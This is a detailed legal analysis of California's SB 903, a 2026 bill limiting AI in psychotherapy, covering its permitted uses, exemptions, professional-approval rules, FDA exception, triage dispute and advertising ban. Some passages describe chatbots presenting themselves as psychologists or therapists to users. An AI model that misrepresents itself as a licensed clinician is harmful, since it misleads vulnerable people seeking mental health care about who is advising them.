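Under section 4989.83(a), providers and facilitators of psychotherapy could use AI "only" to assist with administrative or supplementary support, except as section 4989.84 provided. Section 4989.84 set out the uses that needed a licensed professional's review and approval, with an exception for some federally cleared tools.

Administrative support included:

- managing appointments and reminders;
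- processing bills and insurance claims;
- drafting general messages about logistics, without therapeutic advice.

Supplementary support included:

- preparing and maintaining client records, including psychotherapy and progress notes;
- analyzing data to track a client's progress or identify trends, with review by a licensed professional;
- finding and organizing outside resources or referrals;
- helping with documentation, workflow or other functions that increase clinical capacity, as long as the licensed professional remained responsible for all clinical decisions and communications.

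Neither list was exhaustive. Another task could qualify if it assisted a licensed professional in delivering psychotherapy and involved no psychotherapeutic communication.

The bill expressly required review for only one of the four supplementary tasks, data analysis. The Board of Behavioral Sciences had suggested in May that Padilla consider requiring it for all four, and its staff noted in August that the bill still did not require review of AI-written progress notes. Many of these notes would have needed approval anyway, because therapists often use a standard format that ends with an assessment and a plan, and the bill separately required approval when AI generated assessment results or treatment plans. AI could still have recorded what a client said about the week without further checks.

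#### The July change to "use of artificial intelligence"

The rule that AI could serve "only" as support dates from 2 July. Earlier versions had reached a similar result indirectly, by defining "use of artificial intelligence" as using AI for administrative or supplementary support and allowing providers to use AI only to the extent that "the use" met the bill's requirements.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection saw that if only support tasks, such as billing, counted as "use", the bill's restrictions on "use" would apply only to those tasks. Handing a client's entire treatment over to AI would not count as "use", so a company could argue that the bill did not restrict it.

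That argument would have been hard to win, because the June text also prohibited providers from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions. But the definition was confusing even without the loophole. The Board of Behavioral Sciences had complained that therapists had to compare several definitions to work out which uses were allowed. Padilla accepted the committee's amendment, which deleted the definition and stated the permitted uses directly. The board's staff thought the new wording was clearer.

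The amendment created a contradiction between section 4989.83, which now limited AI to support work, and section 4989.84, which allowed it to do other things, such as generating a diagnosis, with a licensed professional's approval. On 21 August Padilla added the words "Except as otherwise provided in Section 4989.84" to reconcile them.

The July sentence also restored part of the ban that Padilla had removed in June. Both kinds of support had to assist a licensed professional, so a company could not legally have treated depression entirely through AI, with no such professional involved, unless it obtained the necessary approval or qualified for the federal clearance exception. This would have applied even if the company never advertised therapy.

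*California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office on the day the bill passed, said that SB 903 would prohibit AI from "providing or advertising" therapy. The text did not ban providing therapy with AI outright, but its limit on permitted uses came close to doing so for any service that met the definition of psychotherapy.

### The five exemptions

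Section 4989.87 exempted five activities from all of the bill's rules. Other laws, including AB 489's ban on falsely implying a health care license, would still have covered them.

#### Religious counseling

To be exempt, counseling had to be explicitly faith-based and come from a member of the clergy, a pastoral counselor or another religious leader acting within the scope of their religious duties. Nobody could present it as psychotherapy or a clinical mental health service. The exemption would have covered a minister who used AI to prepare for a meeting with a grieving parishioner, but probably not an app that imitated a minister, because the definition describes counseling by religious leaders.

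The Board of Behavioral Sciences asked Padilla to consider a stricter definition. It was pursuing one in AB 1598, another 2026 bill, to clarify when religious officials are exempt from its own licensing laws. The AB 1598 wording had four conditions:

- The official works solely under the direct auspices of an established faith-based organization.
- The official receives no separate fee beyond their usual pay from the organization.
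- The official does not use terms such as "psychotherapy" in a title or description of services, or imply that they hold a license.
- The counseling takes place in a religious or spiritual context and does not involve diagnosing or treating mental health disorders.

The two definitions could classify the same person differently. A pastoral counselor who charged by the hour in a private office might have been exempt from SB 903 but would have failed the AB 1598 test because of the fee. The board accepted that some variation might be reasonable because SB 903 involved several licensing boards, and it did not consider the change essential. Padilla did not change his definition.

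#### Peer support

Peer support meant encouragement, understanding and guidance from people with personal experience of a mental health condition or of recovery from a substance use disorder. It could not include "clinical intervention", which the bill did not define. A recovery group could have used AI to match new members with volunteers. Support from a chatbot would not have qualified, even if the chatbot claimed to have recovered from alcoholism, because it has no personal experience of recovery.

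#### Self-help and educational resources

Exempt resources had to be available to the public and could not purport to offer psychotherapy. A workbook or a website about anxiety would clearly qualify. The bill did not specify whether an interactive AI program could also be a "resource".

The Board of Behavioral Sciences raised this problem about apps that teach skills from cognitive behavioral therapy. Therapists sometimes recommend them for practice between sessions, such as writing down a frightening thought and testing it against the evidence. The board asked Padilla to consider explicitly allowing such apps under a licensed professional's supervision. Its staff concluded in August that the bill had not addressed the request unless the apps qualified as self-help materials.

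The exemption suited these apps badly. An AI app might have been exempt if anyone could download it, but not if a clinic offered it only to its own patients. Exercises that a clinic assigned to treat a patient's panic disorder would also closely resemble "therapeutic strategies" in a professional setting, which would make them psychotherapeutic communication. The bill could therefore have been stricter with the app when a therapist was supervising the patient than when nobody was. An app with fixed exercises and no AI would have avoided the problem.

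#### Training and simulation

This exemption covered AI used "solely" for training or simulation, such as a simulated patient with whom students practice difficult conversations. A university that offered the same program to real clients would have lost the exemption. The pairing of "training" with "simulation" suggests that Padilla meant training people, though a technology company might have argued that the word included training an AI model. The bill dealt separately with companies that train models on therapy data.

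#### Research

The research exemption had the most conditions. The work had to meet the federal health privacy rules' definition of research, which is roughly a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A clinic's trial of a chatbot, run only to see whether it suited that clinic's patients, would not have met the definition. Only academic or nonprofit research institutions qualified, and they had to follow the applicable rules on ethics, privacy and the protection of human subjects.

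Dartmouth's Therabot trial would probably have qualified for the exemption if it had taken place in California. A startup running the same trial would have needed an academic or nonprofit partner to conduct it, or would have had to comply with the whole bill while testing its product. Excluding companies would have made it harder to disguise a commercial launch as an experiment, but also harder to run some useful trials.

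### Example: asking a chatbot about panic attacks

Suppose a woman at home tells a general-purpose chatbot that her heart races whenever she drives on the freeway and that she is afraid she will die. The chatbot explains what a panic attack is, teaches her a breathing exercise and suggests that she start with short drives at quiet times. She comes back the next evening and tells it how the first drive went. No board or court ever applied the bill, so the following analysis is an interpretation of its text.

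The conversation was probably not psychotherapeutic communication. It did concern a specific problem, so the exclusion for general wellness advice would not have helped the chatbot's maker much. But she was at home, with no clinic or professional involved. Being at home would not settle the matter by itself, because people also see licensed therapists by video from home, and the bill surely covered those sessions. It makes more sense to read "setting" as the kind of service than as the room. A general-purpose chatbot that its maker does not offer as clinical care would still fall outside the definition.

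The definition of psychotherapy services did not mention a setting, but it covered services "provided to diagnose or treat" a disorder, which suggests that the provider's purpose matters. A chatbot that a company provides for answering questions, writing emails and many other tasks does not obviously become a treatment for panic disorder because one user asks it about panic attacks.

Triage is harder to rule out. If the chatbot asked how often the attacks happened and then told her to see a therapist within a week, it would have assessed her symptoms and judged how urgently she needed psychotherapy. That would fit the definition of triage wherever she was. Under the August amendments, AI could recommend without approval that someone who had expressed serious mental health concerns discuss their need for psychotherapy with a licensed professional. That would have protected the advice to see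 a therapist, but perhaps not the judgment that she should go within a week.

Governor Newsom read the bill more broadly. In his veto message, which CalMatters reproduces, he wrote that its definition of psychotherapy services would capture "general-purpose AI systems not even structured or deployed to deliver that care". The definition can be read that way if "provided to diagnose or treat" refers to what a service does for the user, whatever its maker intended. Teaching someone to face a feared situation gradually could then count, because it is a standard treatment for panic. The purpose section's reference to "unregulated artificial intelligence systems" gives this reading some support. Under it, almost everything the chatbot did for the woman would have been unlawful without approval or federal clearance, because the chatbot was not assisting a licensed professional.

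The narrower reading is more convincing. The legislature had removed the word "improve" and the general ban on offering psychotherapy without a licensed professional, so it would be surprising if the remaining text made it illegal for ordinary chatbots to give practical advice about panic attacks. Still, the legislature could have excluded general-purpose systems in a sentence and did not. A cautious company might have restricted its chatbot's answers to avoid the risk.

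On the narrower reading, the bill would not have covered much of the mental health advice that people get from AI. The Assembly privacy committee cited *Large Language Models as Mental Health Resources* (2025), a study by Tony Rousmaniere and colleagues in which nearly half of respondents with mental health challenges had used a chatbot for psychological support. The bill would probably not have covered Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT either. News coverage could give a different impression. The subheading of *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026) said a licensed professional would have to "validate AI-generated advice", without limiting this to advice given as part of psychotherapy or triage.

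The answer would change if a clinic put the same chatbot in its patient portal to help people with panic disorder between appointments. The clinic would be providing the chatbot in a professional setting to treat a disorder, and the breathing exercise and the short drives would be therapeutic strategies. A licensed professional would have had to review and approve the chatbot's part in the conversation, unless the chatbot qualified for the federal clearance exception.

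## The final text: what a licensed professional had to review and approve

In the enrolled text that GovBuddy reproduces, section 4989.84(b) listed five things that no person or company could allow AI to do "without review and approval by a licensed professional":

- make therapeutic decisions;
- interact directly with patients or clients in psychotherapeutic communication, unless the tool had federal clearance and met federal privacy rules;
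- produce diagnoses, treatment plans, assessment results or recommendations about therapy;
- detect a person's emotions or mental state;
- carry out triage or screening.

The rule applied only to AI "used in connection with the provision of psychotherapy services" or with triage or screening. The press description of a professional validating "AI-generated advice" suggests a much broader rule, one that would cover a chatbot's advice about a mortgage or a diet. The description also leaves out software that gives no advice but would have needed approval, such as a program that analyzes a client's voice for signs of depression or one that determines who waits longest for an appointment.

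### The five acts

#### Therapeutic decisions

The bill did not define "therapeutic decision." The ordinary meaning covers choices about a client's care, such as whether to start a new kind of exercise, meet less often or end treatment. Unlike a recommendation, which leaves the choice to someone else, a decision takes effect. If an app moves a client from relaxation exercises to confronting a feared situation because her last three scores improved, it has made a decision, and her therapist might not find out until the next session.

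Until July, the bill restricted only "independent" therapeutic decisions, wording from the Illinois act. A clinic could have argued that the app's decisions were not independent because a therapist had chosen its settings. After Padilla removed the word, the clinic would have had to argue that choosing the settings amounted to approval.

#### Direct communication with clients

This rule covered AI that speaks or writes to clients as part of their treatment, "in any form", so it would have applied to a talking avatar as well as a text chatbot. It would not have applied to an email that AI drafts and a therapist reads, corrects and sends, because the therapist is the one communicating.

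One complaint to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences concerned a therapist who used AI to guide a session. The bill would probably have allowed this if the AI put suggested questions on the therapist's screen. Even if the suggestions were therapeutic recommendations, the therapist would have reviewed each one before deciding whether to ask it. A client who objected would have had to rely on the separate consent rule for AI recording and transcription.

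#### Recommendations, assessment results, diagnoses and treatment plans

Approval makes the most sense here, because a professional can read a treatment plan and correct it before anyone acts on it. But it can be hard to tell when AI has produced something that needs approval. The bill let AI process insurance claims as administrative support, and claims normally include a diagnosis code. Software that copies the therapist's diagnosis onto the form hasn't generated a diagnosis, but software that chooses the code from the session notes has, even if the clinic bought it as a billing tool.

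#### Emotions and mental states

The obvious targets were tools that analyze a client's face, voice or writing for signs of sadness, anger or suicidal thinking. But the bill did not define "detect", and the word could cover much more. A transcription program that inserts "[crying]" has arguably detected an emotion, as has a chatbot that replies sympathetically when a client types that she feels hopeless. Boards might have limited the rule to tools whose purpose is to detect emotions, but the text contained no such limit.

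#### Triage or screening

This rule would have applied to AI that sorts callers on a hospital's intake line and AI that ranks patients on a therapist's waiting list. It became the most disputed of the five rules.

### From bans to approval in July

The June text required review and approval for only one of the five acts. It banned the other four, with an exception for certain FDA-approved tools. On 1 July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection announced that Padilla had agreed to make "without review and approval by a licensed professional" an "umbrella qualifier", meaning it would apply to all five acts. The amended text appeared the next day.

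| Act | June text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Therapeutic decisions | Banned if "independent" | Allowed with approval |
| Direct psychotherapeutic communication | Banned unless the tool had FDA approval and complied with federal privacy law | Allowed with approval; no approval needed if the tool had FDA approval or clearance and complied with federal privacy law |
| Recommendations, assessment results, diagnoses, treatment plans | Allowed with approval | Allowed with approval |
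| Detecting emotions or mental states | Banned | Allowed with approval |
| Triage or screening | Banned | Allowed with approval, apart from some routine tasks that needed none |

This amendment did much more than clarify the bill, although the committee presented it as one of several "clarifying amendments" that brought the bill closer to Padilla's intent. The June version would have barred a clinic from using AI to listen for distress in a client's voice, while the July version would have allowed it if a professional approved.

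A smaller change made approval easier to get. The June text required diagnoses and treatment plans to be approved by "the" licensed professional, which suggests the one treating the client. The July text required only "a" licensed professional, so a company could have employed a few clinicians to approve AI output about people they had never met.

The amendments also changed the opening of the rule, which in June had applied to people and companies "when providing psychotherapy services" or conducting triage or screening. From July it applied when they used AI "in connection with" those activities, so a board could more easily have pursued a software company that supplied the AI but treated nobody itself.

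An Assembly Appropriations Committee analysis for 5 August, which CalMatters publishes, covered the July text but still listed four of the five acts as prohibited, without mentioning that approval would permit them. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill "prohibits or severely limits" useful clinical tools "even where the clinician retains full responsibility for care". By August, "severely limits" was a fairer description than "prohibits".

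### The exception for FDA-cleared tools

An AI tool could have conducted psychotherapeutic communication without a professional's approval if the FDA had approved or cleared it "for that use" and it complied with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. A company with clearance to treat insomnia could not have relied on the exception to treat panic disorder.

Padilla added the words "or cleared" in July. The June wording would have excluded products that the FDA had cleared but not approved. The FDA reserves approval mainly for the highest-risk medical devices. It clears a device that is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, and most medical software that the agency reviews goes through clearance.

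The new wording may still have left a gap. The FDA has another route, De Novo, for low- and moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. Through it, the FDA grants marketing authorization, which is technically neither approval nor clearance. The first generative AI therapist might well need this route.

In the June text, tools the agency had "authorized" were exempt from the whole bill, but Padilla deleted that exemption in July because it made the narrower exception pointless. Without it, a company with a cleared diagnostic tool would have needed a professional to approve the tool's diagnoses and would have had to follow the rest of the bill, including the rules on consent to recording.

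The remaining FDA exception covered only direct communication, so it was narrower than it looks. If an FDA-cleared chatbot suggested that a client try a new breathing exercise, the conversation needed no approval, but the suggestion may have been a therapeutic recommendation, which the exception did not cover. If the chatbot noticed that the client sounded frightened, it may also have detected an emotion, which the exception did not cover either. The text left unclear whether these acts counted as part of the permitted conversation. A court might have decided that they did, since a therapy chatbot that can't recommend anything or notice distress has little use.

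There may still be no generative AI therapy tool that could have used the exception. The committee's analysis named no therapy chatbot with FDA clearance. Its one example of a company that had trouble with FDA authorization was Woebot, whose chatbot was only scripted. A generative chatbot is harder to test, so clearance would probably be harder to get.

### The dispute over triage tools

Hospitals and large clinics can use AI to sort requests for care, so that a person in crisis does not wait behind someone with a mild problem. The June text would have prohibited this in mental health care. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Business and Professions warned in their analysis for the 16 June hearing, published by CalMatters, that the ban could stop providers from using AI to "prioritize patients in crisis". They asked Padilla to let AI serve "valuable triage functions" without replacing appropriate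 human assessments.

The California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association also objected. In a letter that the Assembly privacy committee quoted on 1 July, they wrote that the bill would limit the use of AI for screening and scheduling, which can "help direct patients to the right care". In their view, these tools support a licensed provider's judgment rather than replace it.

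That is true of a tool that gives a clinician a ranked list to check, but less true of one that sends callers straight to a crisis team or a six-week waiting list. A therapist can catch a bad treatment plan at the next appointment, but if AI wrongly puts someone on the waiting list, there may be no appointment for weeks. This is a good reason to treat triage more strictly than note-taking.

The July amendments allowed AI triage with approval. On 21 August Padilla went further and added subdivision (e), which listed three uses of AI that the bill would neither prohibit nor subject to "prior review and approval":

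- If someone had articulated serious mental health concerns, AI could recommend that they discuss their need for psychotherapy with a licensed professional.
- AI could give someone a standardized screening questionnaire, collect the answers, score them by the questionnaire's standard rules, and send the answers and any score to a licensed professional for review. It could not use the answers or the score to "assess, evaluate, advise, inform, or make any decision" about the person's condition, or about the urgency, clinical nature or appropriate level of their need for psychotherapy.
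- AI could schedule, confirm or cancel appointments, send reminders about them, and provide logistical information before a visit. These tasks could not involve psychotherapeutic communication or amount to triage or screening.

The permission for scheduling added little, because the bill already counted appointments and reminders as administrative support. It also gave the associations less than they wanted. AI could have offered every caller the next free appointment, but offering an earlier one to the caller who sounded most distressed would have been triage, which a professional would have had to approve.

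The permission to recommend a professional was more useful, but its wording was awkward. The person had to have "articulated" the concern, so AI could not rely on a tone of voice or a pattern of late-night messages. The concern also had to be serious, which AI can hardly judge without assessing it.

More worryingly, the list did not mention suicide hotlines or emergency services. SB 243 would have required a clinic to refer suicidal users to a crisis service if its therapy chatbot counted as a companion chatbot. Under SB 903, the clinic might also have needed a professional's approval for that referral if the chatbot had to judge how urgent the person's need was. No sensible board would have punished a clinic for giving a suicidal patient a hotline number, but the legislature could have removed the doubt with a few more words.

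Both associations were still on the Senate's list of opponents on 1 October. Newsom made the same complaint in his veto message, objecting that "routine screening determinations" would need direct approval. His description was accurate, since the August amendment let AI carry out the routine part of screening but not make the determination on its own.

### Example: a depression score of 14

Suppose a clinic's AI gives a new patient a common depression questionnaire. It has nine questions, each about how often a symptom has bothered her in the past two weeks. The answers run from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", so the total can be anything from 0 to 27. She answers 2 to five of the questions and 1 to the other four:

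(5 × 2) + (4 × 1) = 14

The AI sends her answers and the score to a clinician. The August amendment would have allowed all of this without approval. Before the amendment, a score of 14 might have counted as an "assessment result", which AI could not generate unless a professional approved it.

The AI then tells the patient that her score means moderate depression. This is correct on the questionnaire's usual scale, where 10 to 14 counts as moderate. But the AI is now using the score to evaluate her condition, so the clinic would have needed a licensed professional's approval. It would also have needed approval if the AI had told her that she urgently needed treatment, because that is triage. The AI could have sent the same words if the clinician had first reviewed her answers and approved the message.

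Showing the patient the score alone is harder to classify. The permission covered sending the score to a professional and did not mention the patient. The bill also prohibited using the score to "inform" anyone about her condition, or perhaps only to inform a decision about it. The grammar allows either reading, so a cautious clinic would not have shown her the score.

Conversational AI could cause a problem earlier, when it turns the patient's answers into scores. If she answers a question with "most days, I guess", the AI has to choose between 2 and 3. A 3 would bring her total to 15 and put her in the next band. The permission required scoring by the questionnaire's own rules, so the clinic would have been safer having her choose from the standard answers.

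The biggest problem is the ninth question, which asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. Suppose this is one of the questions she answered with a 1. Her total of 14 would not show that. If the AI moved her to the top of the clinician's list because of that answer, it would need approval first, because it would be using her response to judge urgency. Without that step, the clinician would have to open her form to learn that it needed earlier review.

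The clinic could probably have avoided this by using a separate, ordinary program that sends an alert whenever the ninth answer is above 0. Such a program follows a fixed rule and infers nothing, so it would probably not have counted as AI. It would be strange if the bill had allowed the alert from a simple program but restricted the same alert from a more sophisticated one.

A clinic that received 300 questionnaires a week and spent two minutes on each would need 10 hours of professional time. Much of that work would exist anyway, because the permission rested on the assumption that a professional would review the results. Delay is a more serious problem than the workload. A patient who finished the questionnaire on Friday evening might hear nothing until Monday. That wait would be tolerable for most people with a score of 14 but dangerous for a few.

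### What counted as review and approval

The sponsors told the Assembly privacy committee that the bill would ensure "a human in the loop". The text did not explain what the human had to do. "Review" presumably means examining the AI's work, and "approval" means accepting it. Requiring both is stricter than AB 3030, which only requires that a provider has "read and reviewed" an AI-written message. A psychologist who read an AI's treatment plan and filed it without deciding whether it was right would have reviewed the plan but not approved it.

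Beyond that, the bill set no minimum for the review. The professional did not have to record the approval, look at the information behind the AI's conclusion or meet the client. Someone who approved 120 triage results an hour would have had 30 seconds for each. A board might have disciplined them under the bill's separate requirement to use AI in a clinically appropriate way, but it would have had to decide for itself how much attention was enough.

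According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, AB 1979, the broader health care AI bill from the same year, required clinics and other facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals could exercise independent judgment when AI output informed their care of a patient. SB 903 did not directly protect the reviewer's freedom to disagree. For example, a therapist with a target of 120 approvals an hour could refuse to approve any given output, but probably wouldn't do so often.

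#### Whether approval had to come first

Subdivision (b) required "review and approval", while subdivision (e) exempted three uses of AI from "prior review and approval". Courts often presume that a legislature intends different wording to have different meanings. So a company could have argued that subdivision (b) allowed approval after the fact, perhaps when a therapist signed a batch of AI decisions at the end of the month.

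The better reading is that approval had to come first. Someone who may not do a thing "without approval" normally has to get approval before doing it. The questionnaire permission also supports this reading, because it exempted questionnaires from prior review but still required the AI to send the results to a professional "for review". If later review had been enough under subdivision (b), there would have been much less need for that exemption. Approval a month later would also have done little for a client who had already followed bad advice.

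But nobody can review a diagnosis until the AI has generated it. Read literally, the bill would have penalized even a careful therapist who rejected an AI's diagnosis, because the AI would have generated a diagnosis that nobody approved. The legislature surely meant that a professional had to approve the output before anyone used it. That reading works for diagnoses, treatment plans and triage results. It also works tolerably well for detecting emotions, if the software only reports its findings to a therapist.

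#### Approving a live conversation

The phrase "review and approval" has no clear meaning when applied to conversation. Padilla's early drafts used it only for things a person can read and correct, such as treatment plans. The July amendment applied it to exchanges that unfold as the client types. A professional might try to comply in at least four ways.

One reading is that the therapist had to approve every message before the AI sent it. This is the safest reading for clients, but it conflicts with the bill's own terms, which would have allowed AI to interact directly with clients if a professional approved. If a therapist checks and releases each message, the AI is drafting for the therapist and hardly interacting "directly" with the client.

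Another is to approve the chatbot for a particular client in advance, much as a doctor prescribes a drug. The therapist would consider the client's condition, test the chatbot and decide that the client could use it for her panic attacks. This fits the wording better, because the interaction is what must be approved, and the approval must come first. The therapist could read all of a scripted chatbot's replies beforehand, but would have to approve a generative chatbot's replies before they were written. A company might then claim that a professional could approve all of an AI's future diagnoses in the same way, which would defeat the purpose of the rule.

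A therapist could also watch the conversation live and interrupt when something went wrong. That might protect clients well, but watching a message appear isn't approving it, and a therapist who watches one conversation at a time saves no time. Reading the transcripts afterward, as the Therabot trial staff did, takes less effort and can reveal that a client is in danger, but on the better reading of the bill, this review would have come too late to count as approval.

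The most workable interpretation is probably advance approval for a particular client, with someone monitoring the conversations. The licensing boards could have adopted it by regulation. Until they did, a cautious clinic would have had the AI draft replies and a therapist send them.

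## The final text: the ban on advertising chatbots as therapy

The bill would have banned advertising a chatbot as therapy, even where a licensed professional's approval could have made it legal for the chatbot to treat a client. In the enrolled text on GovBuddy, section 4989.84(a) barred any "individual, corporation, or entity" from advertising, or otherwise purporting to offer, psychotherapy services provided by companion chatbots. The ban included "claiming the companion chatbot is a therapist or provides therapy".

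### What the ban covered

The ban would have applied to a psychologist who promoted a therapy chatbot on her practice's website, as well as to the companies that make chatbots. It would probably also have applied to an influencer whom a company paid to praise "my AI therapist".

The bill did not define "advertise", but the word ordinarily covers paid advertisements, websites and app store listings. To "purport" is to claim, so "otherwise purport to offer" extended the ban to claims made elsewhere, such as in a product's name, on its welcome screen or in a sales pitch to an employer.

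The first sentence left a gap because it applied only when chatbots provided "the services", meaning services to diagnose or treat a disorder. A company could have argued that its chatbot couldn't treat anyone and so provided no such services. On that reading, the ban would have covered truthful advertisements but not false ones. The second sentence mostly closed the gap by making the claim itself a violation.

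It was less clear whether the ban covered a chatbot's own replies. If a chatbot told a user it was a therapist but its maker had never said so, the maker might have argued that the company itself had claimed nothing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took the stricter view, describing the ban as including "the companion chatbot claiming it is a therapist". A board would probably have read it the same way, since a company could otherwise have avoided the ban by having its chatbot make the false claims.

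The ban covered only companion chatbots, as SB 243 defines them. A company could still have advertised "digital therapy" from an app with a fixed menu of replies. It might also have avoided the ban by making its chatbot forget each user after every session, because the definition requires the ability to sustain a relationship. That change would have made the product worse for users without making the advertisement more accurate.

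### What the ban left out

#### Support without the label

Subdivision (a) did not prohibit a chatbot from comforting someone, teaching coping skills or talking through a depressive episode. The company only had to avoid presenting this as therapy. The limits on AI in psychotherapy might still have applied, depending on whether the company was providing or facilitating treatment.

Much of what people call AI therapy involves no such advertising. Someone with a general-purpose assistant on her phone can start confiding in it without seeing an advertisement for AI therapy. CalMatters' August 2026 article *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* reported research that companionship and "therapy" had been the top use of chatbots over the previous two years. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the outlet that people turn to chatbots "because they have unmet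 needs".

#### FDA-cleared products

The FDA exception for direct communication with clients did not extend to the advertising ban. A company whose chatbot the FDA had cleared to treat depression could have let it talk to patients, but could not have advertised it as "an FDA-cleared treatment for depression," because the advertisement would have purported to offer psychotherapy services through a chatbot.

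This looks like an oversight. The June text's general exemption for FDA-cleared tools also covered advertising, but the Assembly privacy committee did not mention advertising when it announced the exemption's deletion.

The gap could also have affected doctors. ATA Action, a telehealth advocacy group, had complained in the spring that the bill would stop providers from prescribing FDA-cleared digital treatments. The final text allowed these products to communicate with patients, but read literally, it would have banned a psychiatrist from telling a patient "this chatbot provides therapy."

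#### Chatbots under professional supervision

The April ban exempted therapy conducted by a licensed professional. Padilla's June replacement dropped that exemption, which made the new ban stricter in this respect, though it was narrower in most others. A clinic that advertised a chatbot as therapy could no longer defend itself by showing that it closely supervised the chatbot.

The clinic could still have advertised its human therapists. An advertisement for "therapy with a licensed psychologist, plus AI exercises between sessions" would probably have been legal, because the psychologist provides the therapy, but one for "therapy from our supervised AI" would have been illegal.

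The bill's exemption for self-help materials would not have protected a company accused of breaking this rule, because it excluded anything that purported to offer psychotherapy. Under the research exemption, a university could have recruited volunteers for a trial of an "AI therapist" without breaking the ban.

### How officials described the ban

The Office of Senator Steve Padilla announced in January that the bill would prohibit AI from "providing or advertising" therapy. That was a fair description of the draft both then and in May, when the office repeated it. The office used the same words in its August press release on final passage, although the ban on providing therapy had been removed almost three months earlier. Further down, the release described the bill more carefully, as banning "offering or advertising" therapy provided by a companion chatbot.

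The Medical Board of California made a similar mistake in its analysis of the 2 July text. It wrote that nobody could "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" psychotherapy through companion chatbots. The word "provide" does not appear in that sentence in the copy of the text that the California Board of Behavioral Sciences attached to its analysis. The Medical Board seems to have combined the verbs of the April ban with the chatbot wording of the June ban. The opening summary of the Medical Board's analysis correctly mentioned only advertising.

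A senator who read only the opening summary of the Senate floor analysis for the final vote would also have thought the old ban was still in the bill. The analysis, which CalMatters publishes, began by saying that the bill prohibited "using, advertising, or offering" psychotherapy unless a licensed professional conducted it. In his veto message, Governor Newsom also described a ban on using companion chatbots in psychotherapy, although the bill allowed their use with approval or FDA clearance.

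The difference between "offer" and "purport to offer" would have mattered most to companies that avoid the word "therapy". A company arguably offers therapy if its chatbot treats people's depression, whatever the company calls it, but it purports to offer therapy only if it says or implies that it does. Because the bill separately limits AI in psychotherapy, these descriptions are less misleading about the bill as a whole, but they are still wrong about subdivision (a).

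### Three products under AB 489 and SB 903

AB 489, the 2025 law on professional titles, already restricts how companies may present AI. The two rules overlap, but each covers things that the other does not:

| | AB 489 | SB 903's advertising ban |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Any AI system | Companion chatbots |
| Services | Any licensed health profession | Psychotherapy |
| Prohibited claims | Terms that falsely imply a health care license or a licensed human provider | Offers of psychotherapy, and claims that the chatbot is a therapist or provides therapy |
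| The chatbot's own replies | Expressly covered | Not mentioned |

#### The "Psychologist" character

CalMatters described a chatbot character called "Psychologist" that presented itself as an expert in "empathy" and "active listening". It answered messages about anxiety and sadness with reassurance, questions and advice, and described its own softening expression in italics. A disclaimer in smaller type said that it was AI and that users should treat its words as fiction.

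AB 489 probably forbids this already, because "psychologist" is a protected title in California. The Office of Assemblymember Mia Bonta (2025), who wrote the bill, said in a press release on its passage that it would cover chatbots that misrepresented themselves as psychologists.

The disclaimer gives the company some defense. AB 489 separately prohibits implying that a licensed "natural person" is providing the care, and a notice that the character is not a real person makes that violation harder to prove. The company could also argue that a fictional psychologist doesn't claim to hold a license, just as an actor playing a psychologist doesn't. That argument isn't very convincing, because the character advises real people about their real problems and the disclaimer is in smaller type.

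SB 903 would have added little. A board could have argued that calling a chatbot "Psychologist" amounts to claiming it is a therapist, but the company would have replied with the same argument about fiction. AB 489 would have remained the better law for this case because it names the chatbot's functionality and counts each use of a prohibited term as a separate violation.

#### A product sold as an "AI therapist"

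The sponsors' list of products included Abby under the name "Abby-Your AI Therapist". CalMatters found that some mental health apps, often with paid subscriptions, were marketed as "pocket therapists" or "AI coaches".

AB 489 is a poor fit for these names. Customers can see from the name "AI therapist" that the therapist is not human, so it hardly implies that a licensed person is providing the care. A board could still argue that "therapist" implies a license. That argument would be easy to make if the company wrote "licensed marriage and family therapist", but it is more doubtful for "therapist" alone, since massage therapists use the word too.

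SB 903 would have removed the doubt if Abby met the definition of a companion chatbot, because Abby's name alone would have counted as a claim that the chatbot was a therapist. A disclaimer at the bottom of the screen would probably not have made the name legal. "Pocket therapist" would have been just as risky, but "AI coach" would have been safe unless the company also claimed to treat a disorder.

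Including Wysa on the same list was more questionable. The Assembly privacy committee described it as designed to provide clinical therapy, but Senate staff disputed that it made medical claims. Whether Wysa violated the advertising ban would have depended on what the company told the public.

#### A wellness app that disclaims therapy

AB 489 does not forbid an app that calls itself a "calm companion", states plainly that it does not provide therapy and helps users with stress, as long as its replies also avoid professional titles. SB 903's advertising ban would not have forbidden it either.

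One line of marketing could change the answer. "Beat your depression in four weeks" contains no professional title, so AB 489 probably does not apply. But it promises to treat a disorder, which is how SB 903 defined psychotherapy services. The company would have purported to offer psychotherapy without using the word, and a contradictory disclaimer elsewhere in the app would not have withdrawn the promise.

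A careful company could have avoided the problem by promising to help users "feel better" and changing nothing else. Customers might have had a more realistic idea of what they were buying, but the safety of the conversations would not have changed.

### The objection that the bill duplicated existing law

The California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association told the Assembly privacy committee that section 4989.84 was "likely duplicative". They argued mainly that licensing law already prohibited unlicensed people from providing or advertising a licensed service. They also warned of "unintended consequences with existing licensure laws" and proposed deleting several of the section's provisions.

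According to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, the medical practice law makes it an offense even to advertise treatment for a mental condition without a license. Another statute prohibits advertising professional clinical counseling without a license. A company that promised to cure depression with a chatbot might therefore have broken the law already, even if AB 489 did not apply.

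But the older laws were written for people advertising a human practice. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's August analysis said it was uncertain whether title restrictions could be enforced against AI programs or their developers. That was out of date, because AB 489 had settled the question for titles from 1 January. The doubt was more reasonable for the laws on unlicensed practice, because AB 489 changed only their rules on titles.

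The Senate privacy committee came closest to answering the objection. It wrote in April that AB 489 had made "crystal clear" that title laws applied to AI, and that SB 903 "seeks to take the law further" by reaching companies that provided therapy without a trained professional. This was a good answer while the bill banned providing therapy, but once Padilla removed that ban, the answer no longer explained why the state needed another rule on advertising.

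In their letter, the sponsors emphasized the products that Californians were already seeing and wrote that AI tools "represent themselves in ways that resemble clinical care". This is the better defense of the final wording, because a company can create that impression without using a protected title.

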